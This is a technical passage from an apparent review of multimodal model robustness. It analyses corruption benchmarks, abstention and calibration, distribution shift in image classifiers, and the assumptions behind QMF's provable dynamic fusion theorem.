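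Latif and colleagues partly tested whether corruption removes information or only makes it hard to use. They applied 18 visual and 18 textual corruptions, then tried to repair the inputs before giving them to the model. They used networks trained to clean images for the pictures and a prompted text corrector for the questions. Repairs raised accuracy by up to 5.5% overall. Repair can't add information about a particular picture, so a gain means that the damaged input still held information the model had not used. The absence of a gain doesn't show that the information was gone, because repair can also remove information. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, did worse on elastically distorted pictures after image repair.

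Kang and colleagues separate the two kinds of loss more directly. In a blind audit, annotators answered from the damaged input and locked in their answer before they saw the original answer and judged whether it was still defensible. No annotator saw two versions of the same question. The researchers then kept only the questions whose original answer remained defensible and compared the drop in model accuracy with the drop in human accuracy.

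| Condition | Human accuracy, all audited inputs | Original answer still defensible | Model drop | Human drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.7 | 99.3 | – | – | – |
| Worst text corruption | 90.5 | 94.7 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| Worst image corruption | 87.3 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Worst sound corruption | 89.6 | 95.1 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Worst text and image | 80.4 | 88.5 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
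| Worst with all three | 76.2 | 84.8 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 |

The first two columns are percentages, and the last three are percentage points on the remaining questions. The worst text corruption and the worst image corruption are almost equally hard for people, and when human accuracy is matched this closely, text and images are equally fragile. Between clean inputs and the worst joint damage, people lost 20.5 points when every audited input counted but only 4.6 points on the questions with a defensible answer, so much of the apparent human weakness came from questions that the damage had left without one.

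The same reasoning applies to the QMF results. If the test damages photos and recipes independently, a quarter of Food-101 pairs have both inputs ruined. These pairs account for about 23 of the 30.7 points that QMF loses between ε = 0 and ε = 10, and no fusion rule could have prevented that loss. The remaining 7.7 points come from pairs with some usable information, and part of that loss is also unavoidable because one input often isn't enough to identify the dish.

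Removing unanswerable inputs from a test can also bias the results, because the inputs that remain are probably easier. Kang and colleagues' reviewers rejected 83% of the pictures with the heaviest occlusion. Comparing accuracy on the rest with clean accuracy on all 273 questions makes the damage look too mild. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.3% with mildly noisy pictures and half the sound muted, against 84.2% with clean inputs. The damage is unlikely to have helped, since reviewers had rejected 35% of the sound clips muted to that degree. A fair comparison uses clean accuracy on only the questions that remain.

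### When a model should abstain

The best response to an unanswerable input may be to give no answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs $c$, and abstaining is worth 0. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average, so the model should answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is 80%. If wrong answers carry no penalty ($c = 0$), as in a plain accuracy test, a model should always guess.

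QMF and PDF must choose one of 101 dishes for every test pair and cannot abstain. If QMF could abstain at ε = 10, and did so on all the pairs whose image and text were both ruined and no others, it would answer three quarters of the test set and get about 82.6% of those answers right, compared with 62.2% on the full set. The usual accuracy does not measure whether a model can recognise such pairs.

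The benchmark by Al Nazi and colleagues includes an option to abstain. The table shows how often four of the ten models abstained on the synthetic half of the material when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The row for people gives the target rates from human annotators. The last column gives each model's average distance from those targets over the four conditions, in percentage points.

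| | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 | 21 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 22 |
| Phi-4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 24 |

VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 are barely better than a model that never abstained, which would have an average distance of 25. Gemini 2.0 has almost the same score as VideoLLaMA2 for the opposite reason. It abstains on most of the unanswerable questions, but also on many that it could answer.

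With all three modalities replaced, the six models that abstained most often responded correctly in about 59–82% of cases without step-by-step reasoning, and in as few as 33% with it. VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 stayed under 20% without reasoning. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.0's score from 90% to 96% on intact inputs but lowered it from 82% to 53% when everything was replaced. Overall, reasoning still brought eight of the ten models closer to human abstention rates, mostly because they stopped declining questions they could answer.

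When two modalities are replaced, the target depends on the multiple-choice format. If the text describes a dog, the video shows a guitar and the sound is thunder, nothing in the input shows that the dog is the original. People can still choose the right option because the replacements come from 26 other objects, and the answers for the guitar and the thunder are usually both missing from the list. Without a list of options, it would often be sensible to abstain, so the high rates for two replaced modalities don't only reflect mistakes.

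To abstain when it should, a model also needs to become less confident as the evidence gets worse. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5's average confidence fell only from 99.7% with intact inputs to 96.9% with everything replaced, while its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 60.0%. Kang and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked four models to rate their own confidence. On clean inputs, the models were highly confident in 12% to 23% of their wrong answers, compared with 28% to 35% under the worst damage to all three modalities. A confidence threshold chosen on clean data would let many of those errors through.

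### Changes that accuracy misses

Corrupting an image can lower the probability a model gives to an answer without changing the answer it chooses. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called Bench-C to measure such changes. It applies 19 image corruptions at five severities to 849 multiple-choice questions, leaving the wording unchanged, which produces 80,655 corrupted versions. They tested 13 models and recorded the probability each gave to every option.

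Their Robustness Alignment Score, or RAS, compares the probabilities $p$ before and after the damage. It has two ingredients. The first is the entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means that all $K$ options are equally probable:

$$S(p) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The second ingredient is the mismatch between the model's confidence and its correctness:

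$$C(p,y) = \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{top option} = y] - \max_k p_k\,\big|$$

If the top option is right, $C$ is small when the model is confident. If the top option is wrong, $C$ is small when the model is unsure. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ be the changes from the clean to the damaged picture, and let $[x]_+$ be $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

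A positive score means confidence matches correctness better than before. The middle term adds a penalty if the match gets worse while the model becomes more decisive. The last term reduces the credit for a better match if the model becomes less decisive. The score ranges from −2 to 1.

These invented examples have four options, and the first probability in each list belongs to the right answer.

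| Change | Clean picture | Damaged picture | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer loses support | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | +0.58 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Right answer gives way to a confident error | 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.06, 0.04 | −0.31 | +0.35 | −0.46 |
| Wrong answer narrowly becomes right | 0.35, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

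In the first row, RAS shows a large loss even though accuracy doesn't change. In the last row, RAS is negative even though the right answer has gained probability. This is a weakness of the score, which counts a right answer with 40% confidence as a worse match than a wrong answer with the same confidence. The Brier score, an older measure based on squared errors in the probabilities, would count the same change as an improvement.

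All 13 models lost accuracy on average, between 4.0 and 11.5 points, but Sui and colleagues report that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable. Simple arithmetic shows how accuracy can rise. Let $a$ be the clean accuracy, $u$ the share of right answers that become wrong and $v$ the share of wrong answers that become right. Accuracy rises whenever

$$(1-a)\,v > a\,u$$

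The weakest model in the test had a clean accuracy of 35%. If such a model lost 10% of its right answers and corrected 6% of its wrong ones, it would lose 3.5 points and gain 3.9. Its accuracy would rise by 0.4 points even though each right answer was more likely to flip than each wrong one.

Over all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong, 4.8% went from wrong to right, 39.9% stayed right and 43.2% stayed wrong. Combining these shares with the published scores for each group gives a mean RAS of about −0.08, of which only a fifth comes from answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. Models that lose more accuracy also tend to have lower RAS, and Qwen2.5-VL has both the largest loss and the lowest score. RAS therefore detects some deterioration that accuracy misses, but most of what it measures is already visible in the accuracy.

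Bench-C can't show how common these changes are in ordinary use. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and favoured those that added variety or on which three small models changed their answers as the damage increased. This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it also makes unstable answers more common than in a random sample.

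## From artificial corruption to real distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers create such a difference deliberately when they add noise to images or replace text with blanks. Real data can change in several other ways, and a model that handles one kind of change well may handle another badly.

### Four kinds of change

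A model trained on photo-recipe pairs learns from a joint distribution of photos $x_1$, recipes $x_2$ and dishes $y$:

$$p(x_1, x_2, y) = p(y)\; p(x_1, x_2 \mid y)$$

The first factor is how common each dish is, and the second describes the photos and recipes that go with it. Either can change.

| What changes | Example | Do noise and blanks imitate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | A dim photo of pho | Partly |
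| Content or style | A new cuisine | No |
| Class frequencies | A seasonal menu | No |
| Relation between image and text | A caption attached to the wrong photo | No |

Gaussian noise resembles the grain in a dim photo, though it poorly imitates the loss of contrast that darkness also causes. Blanks resemble the gaps in a recipe that a scanner could only partly read. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) use "covariate shift" to mean a change in the inputs that leaves the right label for any given input unchanged. Mild noise fits this definition well, but noise at ε = 10 fits only loosely because the photo is too degraded to determine a label.

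A new cuisine changes the content of the inputs. A recipe site that expands from the United States to Vietnam might receive pho recipes with unfamiliar herbs, bowls and wording. Because the photos are sharp and the recipes complete, a rule that weights image and text by how damaged they are would not favour either. For any dish outside the 101 on the list, every available label is wrong.

When a menu changes with the season, some dishes become more common, but each still looks the same. Suppose pho and ramen were equally common in training, and the model assigns an image of soup probabilities of 0.6 for pho and 0.4 for ramen. If the winter menu makes ramen four times as common as pho, the odds of pho to ramen become 0.6 to 1.6, so ramen is the better answer, with a probability of 73%. Adding noise to images or blanking the text can't test for this shift because it leaves the number of examples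 of each dish unchanged.

Attaching captions to the wrong photos changes only the pairing, not the set of photos or the set of texts. Given a sharp photo of pho and a complete ramen recipe, the image and text classifiers could each be confident in a different dish. Their disagreement is a sign of the mismatch, but it doesn't show which input is wrong. Noise also weakens the link between a photo and its recipe, but it doesn't replace the evidence for pho with real evidence for ramen.

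### The premises behind the noise test

To conclude that a method is more reliable in use because it is more accurate under noise and blanks, one has to assume the following:

1. The higher score reflects resistance to damage, and not only higher accuracy on clean data or a lucky set of runs.
2. Damage is about as common in use as in the test.
3. Accuracy is the part of reliability that users need.
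4. Resistance to Gaussian noise and blanks extends to the faults of real photos and texts.
5. Resistance to damage extends to new content, new class frequencies and mismatched pairs.

Clean accuracy can't explain all the differences on Food-101. *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* reports that MMBT, a network that processes picture and text together, scores 91.52% on clean pairs and TMC scores 89.86%, but at ε = 10 TMC leads with 61.37% against 56.75%. On NYU Depth V2, however, QMF's lead over late fusion disappeared when Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison, so a method's lead has to be checked for each dataset.

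The premise that half the photos and half the texts are damaged will usually be false for real collections. If only 5% are damaged, most of QMF's estimated lead over late fusion on Food-101 comes from clean pairs.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's low confidence is a sign that its answer is wrong. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on HAC, a set of video clips in which humans, animals or cartoon characters perform the same seven actions. They trained models on two of these groups and tested them on the third. CMRF, a method designed for such changes, was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (69.4% against 68.9%). But when a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, CMRF was more confident in the right one only 79.0% of the time, the lowest figure among nine methods, compared with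 81.2% for ordinary training.

The last two premises are about transfer from artificial changes to natural ones. Most of the evidence on them comes from image-only classifiers.

### Artificial and natural shift in 204 image classifiers

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on versions of ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Their 213 test conditions included 38 types of corruption, pictures redrawn in other styles, and adversarial changes. They also used seven natural shifts, which consist only of unmodified images. For example, ImageNetV2 contains new photos collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in various scenes.

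A model that does better on a new test set may simply be a better classifier, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. (They fitted it on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.) If $\beta$ is this prediction, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

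$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose model A falls from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 68% for A and 80% for B, A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4 points, even though B is more accurate on both tests.

A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a given model. Liang and colleagues define both terms differently in MultiBench. For example, on a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness in Taori and colleagues' results. They lost less accuracy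 than expected given their accuracy on the original data, but were still less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary models.

For the standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00). Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, or about 6% of the variance, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes. Several models were much more robust to corruptions than expected, but barely more robust to new photos than expected.

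The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. One model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and one trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. Quantity alone wasn't enough, since another model trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Training on smaller random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

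Corruption tests may still be informative despite the low correlation. The gains on ImageNetV2 were so small that measurement error could hide part of a real relationship. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many corruptions, and some individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, were better predictors of performance on new photos. But models trained on brightness changes or blur didn't gain much robustness to new photos, so even these correlations may not reflect a cause that developers can use.

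### Gains that did transfer

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the general claim and collected new natural test sets to check it. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Another set contains Google Street View images of shopfronts that differ from the training images only in country, year or camera. The table gives error rates in percent (lower is better) for the same type of network with different additions to its training.

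| Addition to training | ImageNet photos | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor close to one. Style transfer makes photos look like artworks, and AugMix applies random chains of simple edits. DeepAugment passes photos through an image-processing network with scrambled internal values. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2% while leaving the error on ordinary photos at 8.0%. Higher accuracy on ordinary photos can't explain that gain, so training on artificially altered images did help with a natural shift.

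Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photos that were already blurry when uploaded. Every type of method that helped with the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C also helped with these photos. This supports the premise that resistance to artificial damage extends to real damage, at least for blur.

The French shopfronts are evidence against the broader premise. Every method's error rate roughly doubled on them, and the best method improved on the plain network by only 1.3 points. A different camera or year barely changed error rates. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difference to French architecture and shop design, which is a change in content, as a new cuisine would be. On clothing photos with changed viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, no method helped much beyond what its accuracy on ordinary photos would predict.

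The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with AugMix. The gains transfer when a natural shift changes texture and fine detail, as artificial distortions do, but mostly disappear when the shift changes what is in the picture. In the table, training with simple speckle noise lowered the error on ImageNet-R by only 1.8 points, compared with 6.1 for DeepAugment, and made the network slightly worse on French shopfronts.

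These experiments added distortions to the training data, whereas QMF and PDF are apparently tested on noise without being trained on it. A model that scores well on noise it wasn't trained on might have a more general ability than training on noise produces. The weak correlation that Taori and colleagues found is more relevant to such scores, and it gives little reason to expect this robustness to transfer to new photos.

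### Models trained on images from the web

Whether a corruption counts as a distribution shift depends on the model's training data. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on LAION, a huge collection of pictures and captions from the web, on unfamiliar inputs, because LAION contains grainy, blurry and heavily compressed images. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore come from training on similar corruptions.

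Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures with similar colours, and another covers it with stickers. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on 16 broad classes. One model trained on web images scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on pictures with stickers. Training it on the distortions raised its scores to 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on pictures with stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained usable information. Li and colleagues also collected 11,400 answers from 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions.

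Low accuracy on LAION-C is weak evidence that its distortions are less familiar than those of ImageNet-C, because Li and colleagues chose the strengths so that, at the highest level, either people or one particular model could only guess. They have better evidence from comparing image features, where the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Familiarity with a corruption also doesn't guarantee robustness to it. *Uniformity First* (2025) tested a LAION-trained version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. It reports that ImageNet-C's corruptions still lowered the model's accuracy, and that naming the corruption in the text prompt didn't restore it.

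In the fusion test, the same ε can therefore be harder or easier depending on the image network. A ResNet trained on ImageNet has had few photos with heavy grain in its training data. If a new fusion method uses a web-trained network instead, a better score at ε = 5 might come entirely from grainy pictures in that network's training data, not from the fusion weights.

Even robustness training for these models can fail to transfer. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares ordinary CLIP with a version designed for robustness. The robust version scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photos that an older network misclassified, which was lower than ordinary CLIP. It also did worse on RTA-100, which contains objects labelled with misleading words. SigLIP2, a newer model of a similar type, did better in nearly all the tests. The paper suggests that more varied training data may be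 the reason, which would agree with Taori and colleagues' main exception.

### Natural shift and corruption in multimodal models

The study by Dong and colleagues is one of the few to measure both natural shift and corruption on the same multimodal models. They trained 7,402 networks, using nine methods on six datasets of actions, machine faults and sentiment. Each method got the same data splits and amount of tuning. In most tests, they trained a model on data from several sources, called domains, and evaluated it on a new one, such as a kitchen that was not in the training data.

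Under these conditions, the specialised methods gained little accuracy over ordinary training on the pooled data. With video and sound on HAC, the best method (MOOSA) scored 70.95% and ordinary training scored 68.93%. A model trained directly on the new domain scored 92.81%, so the shift caused a large loss of accuracy that none of the methods eliminated.

Dong and colleagues then corrupted the clips from the new domain. Adding wind noise to the audio lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 points for eight of the nine methods. Adding defocus blur to the video lowered it by 8.0 to 12.8 points for all nine. SimMMDG, which ranked second on uncorrupted clips, fell to seventh. Dong and colleagues conclude that accuracy on uncorrupted clips doesn't reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones.

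That conclusion is plausible but rests on small differences. All nine methods were within about three points of one another before the damage, so a small change could move a method several places. The paper describes MOOSA as rising to first place, but MOOSA was already first in the paper's table for undamaged clips. With nine methods, even a correlation of 0.6 between the two kinds of accuracy would not be statistically significant. The damaged clips also came from an unfamiliar domain, so the experiment doesn't show how corruption affects these methods in a familiar one.

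Natural shifts also differ from one another. The largest CLIP model scored 91.08% on HAC without any training on it, about 20 points above the best specialised method. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos from three kitchens, it scored 32.95%, compared with 59.78% for ordinary training on the other kitchens. Web images include many cartoons and animals, which would explain the high HAC score. The low EPIC-Kitchens score may have little to do with distribution shift, because CLIP never learned to tell actions like "put" and "take" apart in first-person video.

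A second benchmark, also called *MMDG-Bench* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the relation between modalities matters too. It compared two orders of training steps, one that makes each modality's features similar across domains before fusing them and one that fuses them first. It combined each order with five techniques for coping with new domains. With transformer networks, fusing first was better for all five techniques on HAC, by an average of 4.2 points, and worse for all five on EPIC-Kitchens, by an average of 2.5 points.

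Zhan and colleagues argue that the best order depends on how stable the relation between modalities is, but their account is inconsistent. In their abstract, they recommend fusing second when the relation is stable, yet they describe HAC, where fusing first won, as having the stable relation. It is therefore uncertain why the datasets differ, although the difference itself is clear.

### MER-DG in unseen kitchens

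Yarici and AlRegib designed MER-DG for cases where the relation between modalities changes. In a quiet home kitchen, the sound of a knife coincides with its movement, and a fusion model can learn to recognise cutting from that coincidence. In a noisy restaurant kitchen, the sound and movement no longer coincide, even though the knife still looks the same and still makes a rhythmic sound. Yarici and AlRegib call this problem fusion overfitting.

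In the MER-DG experiments, joint training made the separate networks worse. On an unseen kitchen, a video network trained alone scored 59.46%, while one trained as part of a fusion model scored 56.53%. The complete fusion model scored 59.09%, slightly below the video network trained alone, although it could also use the sound. MER-DG adds a penalty that keeps each network's features varied and uncorrelated, so that the network can't keep only what is useful in combination.

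The table compares accuracy, in percent, with and without MER-DG. The rows for damaged inputs also use unseen kitchens, and the noise is added to encoder features instead of pixels.

| Test | Fusion | Fusion with MER-DG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kitchens | 77.21 | 76.88 | −0.33 |
| Unseen kitchens | 59.09 | 62.82 | 3.73 |
| Noise on video features, σ = 1 | 51.14 | 56.27 | 5.13 |
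| Noise on sound features, σ = 1 | 54.73 | 59.86 | 5.13 |
| Video removed | 38.47 | 43.18 | 4.71 |
| Sound removed | 48.15 | 54.27 | 6.12 |

MER-DG improves accuracy in unseen kitchens but not in familiar ones, so the gain is specific to the shift. Its lead is 3.73 points on undamaged inputs and grows by 1.0 to 2.4 points when the inputs are damaged. With noise, part of that growth could come from the penalty's effect on the scale of the features. The results with a missing modality don't have this problem, and they support the idea that the networks depend less on each other.

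These parallel gains don't establish a general link between robustness to noise and robustness to new domains. MER-DG could cause both by making each network more useful on its own, while another method might improve only one. Adding Gaussian noise to the features during training is a likely candidate. When Yarici and AlRegib tried it, accuracy in unseen kitchens was 58.96%, no better than the 59.09% without it. They don't report that model's accuracy under test noise, but if it resisted noise better, as one would expect, it would have gained one kind of robustness without the other. Finding a general link would require comparing the gains from many methods, as in Taori and colleagues' study.

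The size of the gain under domain shift is also uncertain. On HAC, MER-DG raises the accuracy of the fusion model with video and sound from 63.70% to 71.43%, a gain of 7.7 points. Ordinary training scored 68.93% on the same dataset in Dong and colleagues' more heavily tuned experiments. Against that baseline the gain would be 2.5 points, though the set-ups also differ in other ways. On EPIC-Kitchens the two baselines are less than a point apart, so the gain there is better supported.

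### What QMF's theorem assumes

The theorem behind the word "provable" covers late fusion with two classes and logistic loss. With high probability, the dynamic model's error bound is at least as low as the static model's if two conditions hold for every modality $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_m^{\text{dynamic}}] = w_m^{\text{static}}, \qquad r\big(w_m^{\text{dynamic}}, \ell_m\big) \le 0$$

The dynamic weights must have the same average as the static ones and must not be positively correlated with the modality's loss. The correlation has to be negative for dynamic weighting to have an advantage. The proof also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

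Noisy test data violate this last assumption. The covariance argument still holds: if the weights fall as the loss rises on noisy data, they still lower the bound there. But each classifier's expected loss may no longer be low, because a low training error limits the expected loss only on new clean photos, with an allowance for the model's complexity and the number of examples. Training on clean data also does not guarantee that the covariance stays negative on noisy data. That can only be established by measurement, so the noise results are empirical.

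The condition on the averages creates another difficulty. One can provably adjust the weights to match any given static average, but the adjustment depends on the distribution. If noise makes the model give photos less weight on average, the theorem compares it with a static model that also gives photos less weight, while the published tables compare it with one with equal weights.

*Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* measures the correlation between weights and losses on Food-101 test examples. For QMF, its magnitude is 0.498 at ε = 0, 0.652 at ε = 5 and 0.735 at ε = 10, the highest of the five uncertainty measures compared at each severity. A plain energy score, without QMF's extra training step, gives 0.272, 0.429 and 0.510. The table lists all these values as positive, with larger values counted as better, so readers have to infer the negative sign required by the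 theorem from how QMF computes its weights. The table also gives only one value per severity for each measure, whereas the theorem's condition applies to each modality separately.

A stronger correlation under noise doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges its own errors better. Suppose half the inputs are ruined, and their average loss is two standard deviations above that of intact inputs (measured within each group). A rule that gives every intact input one weight and every ruined input a lower one would then reach a correlation of

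$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1^2}} \approx 0.71$$

in size, even if it couldn't tell easy inputs from hard ones within either group. This is close to QMF's 0.735 at ε = 10. The 0.498 on clean data is better evidence of a finer ability, because no one had ruined any of those inputs. It corresponds to about a quarter of the variance in the loss.

The correlation also varies by dataset. The paper lists the only mild correlations on NYU Depth V2 and SUN RGB-D as a limitation. NYU Depth V2 is where QMF lost its advantage over late fusion in Cao and colleagues' rerun, as the theory would suggest.

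### A controlled test of one mechanism

The noise test is better suited to the narrower question of whether a model gives less weight to a visibly damaged modality. Artificial corruption has advantages over natural data here because the experimenter knows which input is damaged and how strongly, has an undamaged version of the same pair, and can assume that the intended label is unchanged. In an unseen kitchen, the lighting, the sounds, the utensils and the timing between sound and movement may all change together, so the experimenter can't tell from a drop in accuracy which change caused it.

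Damaged modalities are also a real problem. McKinzie and colleagues point out that sensors can fail or be added at any time, so a deployed system may not receive the kind of data it was trained on. A model that still relies on a failed camera is unsafe, even if it handles new cuisines well.

According to the QMF paper, the method works because a clean modality resembles the training data and a noisy one doesn't, so the noisy one gets a higher uncertainty and a lower weight. Unlike some other uncertainty methods, QMF was trained without an added set of noisy outliers, so the test can show whether its energy score responds to damage that was absent from training. The correlations measured on Food-101 suggest that it does.

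Accuracy is only an indirect test of QMF's weighting, since Gong and colleagues' version of late fusion, which uses equal weights, nearly matched QMF on Food-101. Researchers could test the weighting directly by publishing the average photo weight for four versions of the same pairs: both inputs intact, only the photo noisy, only the recipe blank, and both damaged. A fifth version with a sharp photo of the wrong dish would show whether the weight changes in response to misleading content or only to visible damage.
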